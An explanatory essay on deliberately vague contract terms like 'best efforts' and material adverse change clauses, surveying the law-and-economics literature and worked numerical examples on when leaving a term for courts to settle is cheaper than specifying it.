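# Deliberately vague contract terms and the costs of forcing parties to specify

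## What is a deliberately vague contract term?

A deliberately vague contract term is one that lawyers write knowing that it leaves much of the obligation open. Terms such as a price, a delivery date or a weight fix the obligation completely at signing. But when a distributor promises its "best efforts" to sell a product, or a landlord agrees not to withhold consent "unreasonably", neither side can list in advance exactly what the words will require. Experienced lawyers often write such terms after hard bargaining over the wording. Legal scholars and economists have been trying to explain why they use them since at least the early 1980s.

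*Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) illustrates the difference between a precise term and a vague one with two widget contracts. One requires the seller to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds. The other requires a widget of merchantable quality, which means roughly that it is fit to sell as ordinary goods of its kind. In a lawsuit over the first contract, the seller's employee testifies to the weight just before delivery, the buyer's employee testifies to the weight a day later, and the court decides whom to believe. In a lawsuit over the second, weight is only one of the facts that might matter, and the parties will argue over which other facts count, and how much, before the court can decide whether the widget was merchantable.

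Scott and Triantis call an observable fact a proxy when a court uses it to judge whether a party met its obligation or whether an event occurred. Parties who write a precise term choose the proxy themselves, while parties who write a vague term leave the choice to a court, which makes it only if there is a dispute. Legal writers also call precise terms "rules" and vague terms "standards".

Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, defines a term as precise to the extent that the drafters supplied its content when writing it, and vague to the extent that they left this to whoever later interprets it. He adapts the definition from Louis Kaplow's work on legislation, where lawmakers face the same choice between a detailed statute and a broad one.

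The words "to the extent" matter because no term is completely precise or completely vague. Even a promise to deliver a widget exactly 0.0025 inches wide needs proof, perhaps from an expert whom the other side will cross-examine. The parties could be more precise by making payment due when the seller produces a particular signed document. "Merchantable" is much vaguer, but it still clearly excludes a widget that arrives in two pieces. Much commercial drafting falls between these examples. A franchise agreement, for instance, may require the franchisee to match the sales of similarly situated outlets, which specifies the comparison but leaves room to argue about which outlets are similar.

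### Ambiguity, gaps and generality

People use "vague" loosely for several other defects, or supposed defects, in a contract. An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, and the difficulty ends once someone establishes which one the parties meant. The stock example, mentioned in Cohen's *Implied Terms and Interpretation in Contract Law* (1998), is a lawsuit over the word "chicken," which can mean any bird of the species or only a young one fit for frying. "Merchantable" poses a different problem, because a buyer and seller can agree on what the word means and still disagree about whether a particular widget is merchantable.

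A phrase can be both ambiguous and vague, as "best efforts" is. Kenneth Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, argues in *What the Heck Does "Best Efforts" Mean?* that in everyday English, a person who does his best to get Super Bowl tickets does whatever makes sense given his finances and enthusiasm, which does not include taking out a loan to pay a broker's price. Litigants, however, relied on the dictionary sense of "best" to argue that the phrase demands extraordinary measures, so it now has two competing readings. A court that adopts the everyday reading resolves the ambiguity, but the phrase is still vague, and the court must work out what made sense for the particular company in its market.

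A gap is a contingency for which the contract has no term. In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), the parties had agreed on the sale of an apparently barren cow, Rose 2d of Aberlone, who turned out to be fertile. Katz (2005) recounts in *Contractual Incompleteness* that the parties had neglected to specify what should happen in that event, so the court had no words about fertility to interpret, vague or otherwise.

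Generality is the easiest of these to mistake for vagueness. A general term applies one instruction to many situations, and that instruction may be perfectly clear. Cohen describes a catchall clause that fixes the price at a stated figure whatever happens and however either party behaves. The clause covers strikes, wars and a doubling of the seller's costs, and nobody has to supply a missing number in any of them. It may fit some of those situations badly, but that is a problem with the bargain rather than with the clarity of the clause.

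Philosophers usually test for vagueness by looking for borderline cases, as with "bald" or "heap". A correspondent whom Adams quotes in *What "Vague" Means in the Context of Interpreting Contracts* pointed out that the difficulty with a word like "material" may instead be that its meaning changes with the context. "Promptly" also depends on context, since the permitted delay is whatever would be reasonable in the circumstances. Thomas's definition covers both borderline cases and dependence on context, because in either case someone has to supply the content later.

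### What courts do with them

When a contract term is vague, a court picks the proxies and then hears evidence on them. The usual illustration is *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corp.*, a New York case of the late 1970s. Falstaff had bought most of the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine. Part of the price was a royalty of 50 cents on every barrel sold over the next six years, and Falstaff promised its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales. The seller later sued, claiming that Falstaff had not made those efforts. According to Scott and Triantis, the trial judge interpreted the phrase by comparing Falstaff's record with the sales of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size and territory. Both firms produced and distributed their own beer, so neither owed a royalty that would reduce its incentive to sell more. The parties could have written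 a similar benchmark into the contract instead of leaving the choice to the judge.

The appeals court upheld the result but described the duty more loosely. *Putting the "Best" in Best Efforts* (Park, 2006) reports that Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself or sell at a substantial loss, but it could not pursue its own profit without fair regard for Ballantine's volume. Other courts have been less willing to define the duty. Park reports that a Florida appeals court left the meaning of "best efforts" entirely to the jury, while Illinois courts have treated a bare promise of best efforts as creating no obligation. The New York City Bar Association (2023) warns that some New York courts will not enforce the phrase without objective criteria for measuring the effort.

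When a contract has a gap, the court has no wording to apply, so it turns to a default rule, a term that the law supplies and that the parties are free to replace. Cohen's example is the open-price provision in the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind American sales law. The court enforces a price the parties name and can supply one if they leave it out, unless they did not want a court to do so. Lawmakers commonly set defaults to match what the parties would have agreed to had they discussed the point, but they set some, known as penalty defaults, against a party's wishes so that the party will raise the point itself. Courts sometimes refuse to fill gaps, on the view that parties who left so much open never meant to bind themselves.

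Interpreting a contract and filling its gaps overlap. A court interprets a best-efforts clause if the contract contains one, but it may also imply a missing clause and must then decide what that clause requires. Default rules are often vague, so parties who leave a gap may end up with a vague term they never wrote. In *New Leaf Assets v. Jerue*, a 2025 Florida appeal cited in *Contract Principles for Business Litigation*, the contract stated no time for performance, and the appeals court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether two years was a reasonable time.

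### Why economists expected parties to avoid vague terms

Economists usually start their analysis of contracts from an ideal, the complete contract, which states what each party must do in every contingency that could arise. A court would only have to enforce it as written. No real contract is complete, because it takes time to foresee every contingency, work out the right response, bargain over it and write it down, and most of the contingencies never happen.

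The second obstacle theorists identified is the difficulty of proof. A fact is verifiable if proving it to a court is worth the cost. In a passage that Scott and Triantis quote, the economist Oliver Hart used his own book as an example. Its quality was observable, because anyone could read the book and judge it. But if he and his publisher had tied his royalties to quality and then disagreed, neither could easily have proved whether the book met the agreed standard. His royalties depended instead on sales, which roughly reflect quality and are much easier to prove.

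Verifiability and precision are separate properties, although the literature often treats them as one. *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) gives the example of a promise to keep information confidential, which drafters can word precisely even though proving a leak may be very expensive. One of Hart's examples is a payment that falls due if the other party makes a specified investment. This term is quite precise but, on his account, unenforceable because no outsider can tell whether the investment took place.

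The older theory therefore predicted that parties would not make their obligations depend on facts that are too costly to prove, and that they would avoid vague terms, which add the cost and uncertainty of judicial interpretation. Alan Schwartz, a contracts scholar, went further and predicted that where the relevant facts were uncertain, courts would not police "best efforts" and would accept any effort above zero. He examined a sample of lawsuits over the phrase and found that courts generally did this. If he was right, the clause was close to worthless, and well-advised companies should have stopped using it.

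Adams searched contracts that public companies had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American securities regulator, and in 2004 published counts that Scott and Triantis reproduce. He found "best efforts" in 627 contracts, "commercially reasonable efforts" in 425, "reasonable best efforts" in 345 and "reasonable efforts" in 307. All four phrases were in regular use, but we can't tell how common each was without the total number of contracts searched. Adams also describes his later survey of the same filings as unscientific. *The Material Contracts Corpus* (Adelson and Nyarko, 2025) contains more than a million contracts that companies filed between 2000 and 2023. Scott and Triantis's own search of a University of Missouri database in February 2005 is a better guide to frequency. Of the database's 24,965 contracts, 4,328, or about 17 percent, had "best efforts" terms, and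 just over half had terms with the word "reasonable".

Parties also bargain over these words, which suggests that the vagueness does not go unnoticed. Scott and Triantis report extended negotiations over small differences between efforts phrases, and Choi and Triantis report similar bargaining over the material adverse change clause, which lets a buyer abandon an acquisition if the target has seriously deteriorated. Many practitioners believe that efforts phrases rank by how much they demand. In this ranking, "best efforts" is at the top and requires a party to do essentially everything in its power, while "commercially reasonable efforts" is lower and does not require any large unexpected expense. According to Adams (2019), in *Interpreting and Drafting Efforts Provisions*, English and Canadian courts accept this ranking, but American courts generally reject it. Some American parties may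 therefore be bargaining over a distinction that a judge would ignore.

The theory therefore predicted that parties would avoid vague terms, but parties who could afford good advice used them heavily. Scott and Triantis argue that theorists had counted the cost of proving a vague term in court but not what the parties save by leaving it unspecified. Adams adds a more ordinary reason for using efforts clauses. Contract liability is strict, so a company that unconditionally promises to obtain a permit is in breach if the agency refuses, however hard the company tried. Promising reasonable efforts lets the company make a commitment even when the outcome depends partly on someone else.

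### Deliberate vagueness and oversight

These explanations assume the parties meant to be vague. Vagueness is deliberate when the parties know their words leave the term's content open and sign anyway, even if they made no calculation about it. But Katz observes that people also leave matters unresolved without realising it, because attention is limited and ordinary language has many gaps.

The text of a contract is poor evidence of why it is silent on a point, because the same silence can have several explanations. In the cow case, the majority opinion suggests that neither side had considered that she might be fertile. The dissenting judge thought that the buyer, at least, knew he was taking a gamble. Katz suggests that the buyer may have seen the cow more recently and kept what he knew to himself.

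*Bloor* raises the same difficulty with a vague term. Victor Goldberg, a law professor who went through the case record, noticed that "best efforts" appears seven times in the agreement, in varied contexts, and concluded that the parties had attached no single meaning to it. Park replies that a promise to maintain "a high volume of sales" reads like a real obligation, but concedes that the drafters may have been careless. The same people fixed the royalty at 50 cents a barrel, so they could evidently be exact when they wanted to be. This hints that they left the efforts clause vague on purpose, but a lawyer can negotiate the royalty with care and copy the efforts clause from the last deal, and a reader could not tell from the wording whether that had happened.

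Lawyers' accounts of their own work differ. Thomas cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who holds that many contract lawyers give little thought to possible litigation. He also cites Claire Hill, who writes that negotiators of complex deals discuss every open point anyone notices, with no apparent concern for expense. Drafters may therefore not have considered a vague term at all, as Posner's view suggests, or may have considered it at length and kept it for reasons other than saving money, as Hill's suggests. Scott and Triantis concede that it is hard to tell how far parties consciously anticipate litigation when they choose their words. Finding out whether a particular term was left vague deliberately takes evidence from outside the contract, such as the drafts the two sides exchanged or the lawyers' own explanation of why they did not specify further.

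## When is it cheaper to leave a term for a court to settle later?

If parties do choose a vague term on purpose, they save money before signing and accept that they may have to spend more later. Richard Posner put this trade-off into an equation in *The Law and Economics of Contract Interpretation* (2005):

$$C = x + p(x)\,[\,y + z + e(x, y, z)\,]$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of the contract and $x$ is the front-end cost of negotiating and drafting it. Everything after the plus sign is back-end cost. The probability of a lawsuit, $p(x)$, falls as the parties spend more on drafting. If there is a lawsuit, the parties spend $y$, the court system spends $z$, and a wrong decision costs $e$. The error cost depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ because a court is less likely to decide wrongly if it has a clearer contract, better evidence or more time.

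The aim is to make $C$ as small as possible, which usually means accepting some lawsuits. Two companies could bring $p$ close to zero by paying lawyers to negotiate every conceivable contingency, but the fees would far exceed anything they were likely to lose in court. An extra dollar of drafting is worth spending only while it takes more than a dollar off the expected back-end cost. If $y$ and $z$ stay fixed, the parties should stop at the point where

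$$-p'(x)\,[\,y + z + e\,] \;-\; p(x)\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial x} = 1$$

The first term is the amount that the last dollar spent on drafting saves by making a lawsuit less likely, and the second is the amount it saves by reducing error in the lawsuits that still happen.

Taxpayers fund the courts, so the parties do not pay most of $z$. Two self-interested companies would therefore ignore that cost and write slightly vaguer contracts than would be best for society under Posner's equation.

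### An invented example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to replace "reasonable efforts" in a supply contract with a page of exact duties. In this invented example, negotiating the page costs 2,000 dollars per contract and cuts the chance of a dispute from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The table compares the two versions for dispute costs of 100,000 and 250,000 dollars, both of which include the risk of a bad decision.

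| Version | Cost of a dispute | Extra drafting | Expected dispute cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 100,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Precise | 100,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,200 |
| Vague | 250,000 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Precise | 250,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |

If a dispute costs 100,000 dollars, the company loses money by drafting the page of duties, even though the page prevents four disputes out of five. Over a thousand contracts, it would spend 2 million dollars on drafting to avoid eight disputes that would have cost it 800,000. Even preventing every dispute would save only 1,000 dollars per contract, half the cost of drafting. The company spends 250,000 dollars on drafting for each dispute it avoids (2,000 divided by 0.008), so the precise version saves money only when a dispute costs more than that.

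The result also depends on how common disputes are. If a dispute still cost 100,000 dollars but the page cut the chance of one from 5 percent to 1 percent, the expected cost would be 5,000 dollars for the vague version and 3,000 for the precise one, including the cost of adding the page. Few companies know these percentages, and critics object that nobody can really do this calculation. But rough estimates are often enough to distinguish a minor duty in a small contract from the price formula in a twenty-year one.

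### Paying once or paying every time

In the example, the company pays the 2,000 dollars again for each contract. If its lawyers could write the page once and reuse it, the precise version would become cheaper by the third contract, averaging about 870 dollars per contract compared with 1,000 for the vague version.

Louis Kaplow applies the same cost comparison to legislation. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow 1997) gives the example of a law to keep hazardous substances out of the water supply. Lawmakers can write a rule by studying the substances, setting safe limits and publishing a list, or they can write a standard that bans the release of "hazardous substances". The list is expensive to compile, but lawmakers pay for it once. The general ban costs little to pass, but each business must then investigate its own waste and guess how a court would classify it, and the court must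 repeat the inquiry in each case.

Rules therefore work best when the same situation comes up often. Kaplow would specify in advance how to dispose of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, because thousands of small businesses handle them and few could work out the dangers for themselves. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, most of the situations a rule might cover will never arise, so it may be better to wait until a case does. The same reasoning applies when every case is different, because each would need its own rule and most of those rules would never be used.

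The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often a situation comes up, because thousands of people may follow a clear rule without ever going to court. Negligence suits are common, but Kaplow points out that some arise from circumstances so unusual that nobody would have thought to write a rule for them.

Kaplow also draws attention to the cost of working out what a vague term requires when nobody sues, which is easy to miss in Posner's equation. A distributor that has promised its best efforts must decide how much to spend on advertising, and may pay a lawyer for advice. In the invented example, if working this out cost 1,500 dollars per contract and the page of duties made it unnecessary, the vague version would cost 2,500 dollars and the precise one 2,200.

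Kaplow thinks that a court applying a standard often reaches an answer no more finely tailored than a rule could give. A tax code, for example, draws far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a taxpayer ought to pay. In a dispute over a modest sum, the two sides will not commission expert studies, and the judge will not spend weeks on the details. Parties who leave a term vague in a small contract should therefore expect a fairly rough decision if they ever need one.

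Standards also become more like rules as courts apply them, because later parties can rely on what a court has said a phrase requires. Scott and Triantis note that decisions like the one in *Bloor* narrow what "best efforts" can mean in later contracts in the same jurisdiction, and the parties to those contracts get the added precision without paying for it. However, Kaplow doubts that waiting for a precedent is generally a good way to make law, because courts often know little more when they decide than lawmakers could have found out at the start.

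### Two parties instead of a lawmaker

A contract usually governs far fewer events than a statute. A clause in a one-off joint venture may apply once or never, and the parties bear the whole cost of writing it, so the case for leaving it vague is stronger than for a law. A franchisor that signs the same form with thousands of outlets is more like a legislature, and should find more details worth specifying.

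Legislators and commercial parties also have different incentives. Legislators decide in large groups and may have their own reasons for leaving a question to the courts or keeping it away from them. In a commercial negotiation, each lawyer represents one client, and the clients bear most of the cost of both drafting and disputes. Scott and Triantis therefore expect commercial parties to come closer than lawmakers to the cheapest mix of precise and vague terms. They assume that both sides are equally well informed when they sign, which they acknowledge is a simplification.

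Parties can also influence how a court will enforce their contract, or send their disputes elsewhere, which people subject to a statute generally cannot do.

### What makes a proxy worth using

Scott and Triantis judge a contract term by how much it improves the parties' behaviour for each dollar spent on writing and enforcing it. In their example, a seller can make a widget with an ordinary veneer or a premium one. The premium veneer raises the cost of production from 500 dollars to 700 and the widget's value to the buyer from 600 dollars to 1,000, so using it creates 200 dollars of extra value. But the seller will use the ordinary veneer unless the contract provides a reason not to, so the parties agree on damages of 400 dollars if he does.

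If a court can always tell which veneer the seller used, the clause is worth having as long as litigation costs the two sides less than 200 dollars in total, even if every such contract ends in a lawsuit. Suppose instead that the court makes mistakes, and that a seller loses 75 percent of the time if he used the ordinary veneer and less than 25 percent of the time if he used the premium one. He expects to pay 300 dollars in damages in the first case and less than 100 in the second. Using the ordinary veneer saves him 200 dollars in production but adds more than 200 to his expected damages, so he uses the premium veneer. If the evidence costs 100 dollars, the parties are still 100 dollars better off than they would be without the clause.

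Contrary to the older theory's prediction, the parties in this example should include the term in their contract, even though the court fails to hold a quarter of cheating sellers liable and may find against almost a quarter of honest ones. In practice, many of these disputes would never reach trial, and the threat of damages would change the seller's behaviour at much lower cost.

### Who should choose it

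The parties could write a specific proxy for quality into the contract, such as "premium veneer", or they could write "high quality" and expect a court to require a premium veneer if the circumstances called for one. The parties would be best placed to choose the proxy after events had unfolded, because they would know both the business and what had happened, but by then they are in a dispute and each wants whichever proxy will win it. The choice therefore falls to either the parties at signing or the court at trial.

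At signing, the two sides share an interest in a good contract, and they know things about their businesses that a court may never learn. But they have to choose a proxy that will work in many possible futures, or write different proxies for different futures. A court needs to consider only what actually happened, although it knows only what the litigants show it and has little stake in whether the contract gave them good incentives. Scott and Triantis conclude that parties should write a precise term when their own knowledge matters most, and a vague one when the right proxy depends heavily on later events.

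A court's hindsight is most useful if the uncertainty clears up before the party has to act. A distributor setting this month's advertising budget can see that a recession has begun and predict that a court will take it into account. But a manufacturer who must build a factory in the first year of a ten-year contract cannot know what demand will be in the fifth. A court that has seen the later sales figures may judge the manufacturer's decision by facts that nobody had when it was made.

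Parties face the same choice when they decide how to compensate a breach. They can fix a sum in the contract, known as liquidated damages, or tie compensation to specific evidence such as a market price. If they do neither, the default is expectation damages, which are meant to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed. The court must then find proxies for the loss, usually by comparing market prices. This is easy for a shipment of wheat, and the price on the day of the breach is more accurate than a guess made a year earlier. But a factory owner who knows that each idle day costs 20,000 dollars may have trouble proving it from market evidence. Scott and Triantis suggest that parties choose liquidated damages when they think their information at signing is better than what a court will have later.

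Parties who choose a precise proxy take the risk that it will stop working. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), an airline and an oil company had tied the price of jet fuel to a trade publication's listed price for one type of crude oil. Anyone could look up the listed price, so it was very cheap to prove. Government regulation after the oil crisis broke the link between the listing and the market price, and the court declined to choose a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have named the listing and added "any other appropriate index", so that the court could look for a substitute if the listing failed.

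The court in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group* (1980) rewrote a price formula although neither side had proposed an alternative. Scott and Triantis think courts should avoid this. Commercial parties can add a general phrase at almost no cost, so if they have written only precise terms, a court should assume they wanted it to apply only those terms.

### Mixed clauses

Most commercial contracts combine precise and vague terms. A loan agreement typically lets the lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower misses a payment, fails to insure important assets or breaks a promise not to take on more secured debt. It often also lets the lender do so if the lender believes in good faith that repayment is in doubt. The list alone would miss dangers that nobody thought of, and would leave a borrower free to endanger the loan in unlisted ways. But the general phrase would cover everything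 on the list, so it is not obvious why lenders include the list.

Scott and Triantis answer that the list limits how a court may interpret the general phrase. Judges conventionally read general words next to a list as covering only things of the same kind. In a 1984 Missouri case, a lease let the landlord evict a tenant for "good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent, serious damage and physical hazards. The appeals court held that keeping a dog did not count. In the loan agreement, this principle makes it harder for a lender to claim that it feels insecure when it really wants the money back to lend at a higher rate. Drafters who want the general words to reach further can write "including but not limited to" before the list.

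The general phrase also affects how courts read the list. When a contract lists only specific items, courts tend to assume that the parties left out everything else on purpose. A Virginia court once held that a list of horses, mules, cattle, hogs, sheep and goats did not include turkeys. A general phrase gives the court some idea of what the items are for, which helps it apply them more sensibly to a case the parties did not foresee.

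Franchise contracts work similarly. Taco Bell's 1996 form required the franchisee to give the restaurant its "best efforts", and to attend training, keep specified opening hours and sell only authorised products. Opening hours come up every day in every restaurant, so by Kaplow's reasoning it makes sense to settle them once in writing. The ways a franchisee might neglect the business or embarrass the brand are too varied to list.

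### When the court gets it wrong

Vague terms give a court more opportunities for error, since it can choose the wrong proxy as well as misread the evidence. Scott and Triantis argue that the effect of this uncertainty on the incentive to perform depends on the choices open to the person performing, although some scholars have concluded that it must weaken the incentive. Suppose an agent would invest 30 dollars in a venture if left alone, and her contract requires 60. If these are her only options, the risk of error weakens her incentive to perform, because she may lose in court after investing 60 or win after investing 30. If she can invest any amount, the risk may lead her to invest too little or too much. Richard Craswell and John Calfee had shown this for uncertain legal standards in general in a 1986 article.

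Suppose, for example, that each dollar the agent invests between 30 and 60 is worth three dollars to the other party, and anything above 60 is worth nothing. She must pay three dollars for every dollar by which the court thinks she fell short of 60. The court's estimate is always wrong by 10 dollars, and is equally likely to be high or low. If she invests exactly 60, there is a 50 percent chance that the court will estimate 50 and order her to pay 30 dollars, so her expected liability is 15. Each additional dollar she invests reduces that by 1.50, so she gains by investing more until she reaches 70, although the last 10 dollars benefit nobody else.

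Now suppose the court is much less accurate. It finds the true figure one time in five, and otherwise picks a number unrelated to what she did. An extra dollar of investment lowers her expected liability by only 60 cents, so she stays at 30.

In a 1994 article, the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield objected to treating courts as either able or unable to verify a fact, when they actually make mistakes more or less often. Scott and Triantis report that she also showed that some overinvestment can be better than the underinvestment that would occur without the clause. In the invented example with the more accurate court, the clause leads the agent to spend 40 dollars more, and the other party gains 90 dollars. So the clause creates 50 dollars of value before litigation costs, compared with 60 if the court made no mistakes.

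Negligence law has the same problem. A doctor who takes slightly too little care may be liable for the whole of a patient's injury, while one who takes slightly more may owe nothing. A doctor who is unsure how much care the law requires therefore has reason to take much more than might be needed. Kaplow mentions the suggestion that this is why fear of malpractice suits leads to unnecessary tests and treatment. A contract that imposes a large fixed penalty for narrowly missing a vague target should likewise encourage excessive caution.

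Scott and Triantis also point out that parties who avoid an uncertain proxy may end up with a certain but bad one. Suppose a court might judge a widget's merchantability by its weight or its colour, and the seller cannot tell which. If both turn out to be better guides to quality than anything the parties could have named at signing, the vague term gives the seller a stronger reason to make a good widget than a precise term would have.

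### Making disputes cheaper

A civil court decides which side's account is more likely, using evidence that the two sides choose to pay for, and it can end a weak case before trial. Vague terms therefore cost less to enforce than some economists thought. Those who considered them too expensive tended to imagine a court investigating the facts until it was sure of them. Costs can still be too high, because by the time of trial the parties are only dividing a loss, and each will spend money to shift more of it onto the other. Kaplow makes the same observation about litigation generally. Choi and Triantis argue that some of this spending can be useful, but Scott and Triantis mostly treat it as a cost to reduce.

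Most of the saving comes from settlement. Suppose a plaintiff expects a court to award $90,000, the defendant expects it to award $60,000, and a trial would cost each of them $20,000. The plaintiff expects to net $70,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $80,000, so both prefer any settlement between those figures. According to the legal economist Steven Shavell, whom Scott and Triantis quote, a settlement can benefit both sides unless the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by more than their combined trial costs. Expensive trials therefore encourage settlement, so a vague term is likely to cost less than a full trial would.

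Parties can also assign the burden of proof in the contract. Scott and Triantis give the example of an agent who must either perform a task, which costs her 100 dollars, or pay 105 dollars in damages. Proving that she performed would cost her another 10 dollars. If the other party must prove a breach, he has no reason to sue an agent who performed, so performing leaves her 5 dollars better off. If she must prove performance, performing costs her 110 dollars in total, so she would rather pay the damages. In other cases it makes more sense to put the burden on the person performing, for instance when she holds the only document that would settle the question.

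Companies use this technique in indemnity agreements, which protect their directors from legal costs. Delaware law allows this protection only if the director acted in good faith, a vague standard. A director would normally have to prove good faith, and an honest one might worry that the company would later dispute it. One company's standard form, from DAOU Systems, presumes good faith and requires anyone who disagrees to disprove it by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than civil courts normally use. Scott and Triantis found 134 indemnity agreements that raised the standard of proof in this way in the Missouri database where they had counted "best efforts" terms. They argue that adjusting the burden of proof lets parties keep a good-faith condition they might otherwise have dropped. They also suspect that some companies may be using the technique to get around the law's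 good-faith requirement.

The parties can also choose someone other than a court to settle a vague term. Many franchise contracts send disputes to arbitration, where someone who knows the industry can interpret a phrase like "best efforts". Building contracts often make the final payment due when an architect certifies the work. The architect understands construction and has a reputation to protect with both owners and builders. A court will usually presume the certificate is right unless someone shows fraud, bias or a mistake.

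Scott and Triantis predict that parties will use vague terms more often if they can make disputes cheaper, because they then have less to gain from spending money on drafting. Suppose a dispute costs 300,000 dollars for the company considering a page of exact duties. The vague version costs 3,000 dollars per contract and the precise one 2,600, so the company should pay for the page. If an arbitration clause halves the cost of a dispute, the vague version costs 1,500 dollars and the precise one 2,300, so the company should go back to "reasonable efforts".

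Part of this saving may disappear, because cheaper proceedings make claims easier to bring and harder to settle. In the settlement example, if a trial cost each side 10,000 dollars instead of 20,000, the plaintiff would expect to keep 80,000 afterward and the defendant would expect to lose only 70,000, so no settlement would satisfy both. If halving the cost of a dispute also doubled the number of disputes, the supply company's expected costs would return to 3,000 and 2,600 dollars, and the page of exact duties would again be worth paying for.

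## Can costly litigation make a vague term work better than a precise one?

Choi and Triantis (2008), in *Completing Contracts in the Shadow of Costly Verification*, argue that the expense of a lawsuit can count in favour of a vague term as well as against it, because it discourages people from making claims they will probably lose, an effect known as screening. In Posner's equation, the expense counts only against the term. Two years later Choi and Triantis applied their argument to corporate acquisitions, where one of the most heavily negotiated clauses is very vague even though the stakes are high and the lawyers are expert.

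### Material adverse change clauses

A company that agrees to buy another often has to wait for shareholders or regulators to approve the sale. This typically takes two to four months, and the seller keeps running the business in the meantime. A material adverse change (MAC) clause lets the buyer refuse to close if the business seriously deteriorates during this period. Choi and Triantis cite an American Bar Association survey in which 97 percent of the 2008 agreements had one.

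The clause usually covers changes in the target's financial condition, assets, liabilities, business or operations, and leaves a court to decide whether a change is "material". Nearly all large deals exclude changes in the general economy or the target's industry, unless they hurt the target disproportionately. The buyer therefore bears most of the market risk. The seller bears the risks specific to her company, which she knows more about and can often reduce.

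The parties could use a number instead of the word "material". A clause that lets the buyer leave if annual earnings fall by 20 percent takes one sentence to write, and the company's accounts would usually show whether earnings had fallen that far. Lawyers recommended such thresholds after the attacks of September 2001 and again after the credit crisis of 2008, but Choi and Triantis saw little sign that dealmakers had adopted them. A rare exception was the $2.65 billion buyout of Goodman Global, which required the target to reach a minimum level of earnings.

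The same lawyers use plenty of numbers elsewhere. When Pfizer agreed to buy Wyeth for about 68 billion dollars in 2009, the contract barred Wyeth from spending more than 50 million dollars on any one business before closing, and from hiring anyone on a base salary of 215,000 dollars or more. The contract's MAC clause gave no figure. Drafting costs can hardly explain the omission, since including a threshold would have added almost nothing to the legal bill.

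Practitioners have offered other explanations. Bankers and managers may earn their reward when the deal is signed and have moved on before any dispute, so they have little reason to delay signing over a definition. Choi and Triantis doubt this explains the largest deals, where clients watch their advisers closely. The law professor Steven Davidoff suggested that both sides want room to argue if they later renegotiate the price. But any bargaining advantage vagueness gives one side is a disadvantage to the other, so it is odd that two well-advised companies would both want a vague term.

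Choi and Triantis start instead by pointing out that the available numbers are unreliable. A target's share price may drop because the whole market has dropped, and a bad quarter may reveal little about its long-term prospects. A numerical trigger will therefore sometimes release a buyer when nothing is wrong with the business, and sometimes hold the buyer to the deal when the seller has let the business decline.

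### Three contracts for one acquisition

In their first example, with all figures in millions of dollars, a company is worth 100 to the buyer and 80 to the seller. Before closing, a shock such as the loss of valuable customers or employees will reduce these values to 50 and 40 unless the seller spends 40 on customer relations, staff morale and other things that are hard to specify in a contract. The investment is worth making because the company is then worth 60 to the buyer after deducting its cost, compared with 50 otherwise.

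Both sides can see whether the shock has happened. The seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at signing and in any renegotiation. If the buyer has promised to close whatever happens, the seller receives the same price whether or not she invests, so she keeps the 40. The buyer foresees this and will pay only 50.

Suppose instead that the buyer may leave if some easily proved number, such as the share price, falls below a threshold. The number correctly indicates whether there has been a shock 75 percent of the time. If the seller neglects the business, there is a 75 percent chance that the buyer can leave, and she must then cut the price to 50 to keep him. There is also a 25 percent chance that the number stays high and she can make him pay the original price, $P$. If she does invest, the buyer will want the company at that price even if the number wrongly falls. She therefore invests only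 if

$$P - 40 \;\ge\; 0.75 \times 50 + 0.25 \times P$$

This requires a price of at least 103.33, which no buyer will pay for a company worth 100. The parties end up with a price of 50 and no investment, just as they did without the trigger.

The third contract has a vague MAC clause. The court is right only 60 percent of the time, and a lawsuit costs each side 25. If the seller neglects the business and the buyer refuses to pay the agreed 100, she can sue to make him close. She has a 40 percent chance of winning, in which case she receives 100 for a company that is now worth 40 to her. The expected value of suing is

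$$0.4 \times (100 - 40) - 25 = -1$$

She therefore does not sue and has to accept 50. If she had invested, she would have received 100 and kept 60 after paying for the investment. So she invests, and the buyer, who can also work this out, agrees to the price of 100. The table shows what she would make under each contract at that price.

| Contract | If she invests | If she does not | Her choice |
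|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional duty to close | 60 | 100 | Not to invest |
| Numerical trigger, 75 percent accurate | 60 | 62.5 | Not to invest |
| Vague clause, 60 percent accurate | 60 | 50 | To invest |

The court is wrong more often than the numerical trigger, but a neglectful seller has to pay 25 before she finds out whether the court will err in her favour. With the trigger, she can look up the number first and enforce the contract for nothing if it is wrong in her favour. Nobody sues under the vague clause here, so the parties pay no legal fees. A precise term would have the same effect if it were equally expensive to prove, so the benefit comes from the cost of litigation rather than from vagueness.

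### Signalling a sound company

In their second example, the seller knows before signing whether the company is sound. Sound companies are worth 100 to the buyer and 70 to the seller. Others have a hidden problem, such as irregular accounts, and are worth 60 to the buyer and 50 to the seller. The buyer finds out which kind he is buying only after signing, shortly before the closing. The owner of a sound company will ask for 100, but the owner of a troubled one might ask for the same.

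If price is the only signal, the buyer must reject four in five offers at 100 to discourage troubled sellers from pretending their companies are sound. A troubled seller who asked for 100 would then have a one-fifth chance of getting it and a four-fifths chance of keeping a company worth 50 to her. That averages 60, the same as she could get for certain by being honest. But four in five sound companies offered at 100 also go unsold. Each failed sale wastes 30, so the average loss per sound company is 24.

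A 75 percent accurate trigger makes it less profitable for a troubled seller to pretend her company is sound. If the buyer accepts her offer, she has only a 25 percent chance of holding him to the price, and otherwise keeps her company. The buyer can now accept four offers in five, and the average loss falls to 6. With a vague clause, a troubled seller could enforce the price only by suing, which would bring her 0.4 × 50 = 20 on average and cost 25. She gains nothing by pretending, so the buyer can accept every offer at 100 that includes the clause, and all the sound companies are sold.

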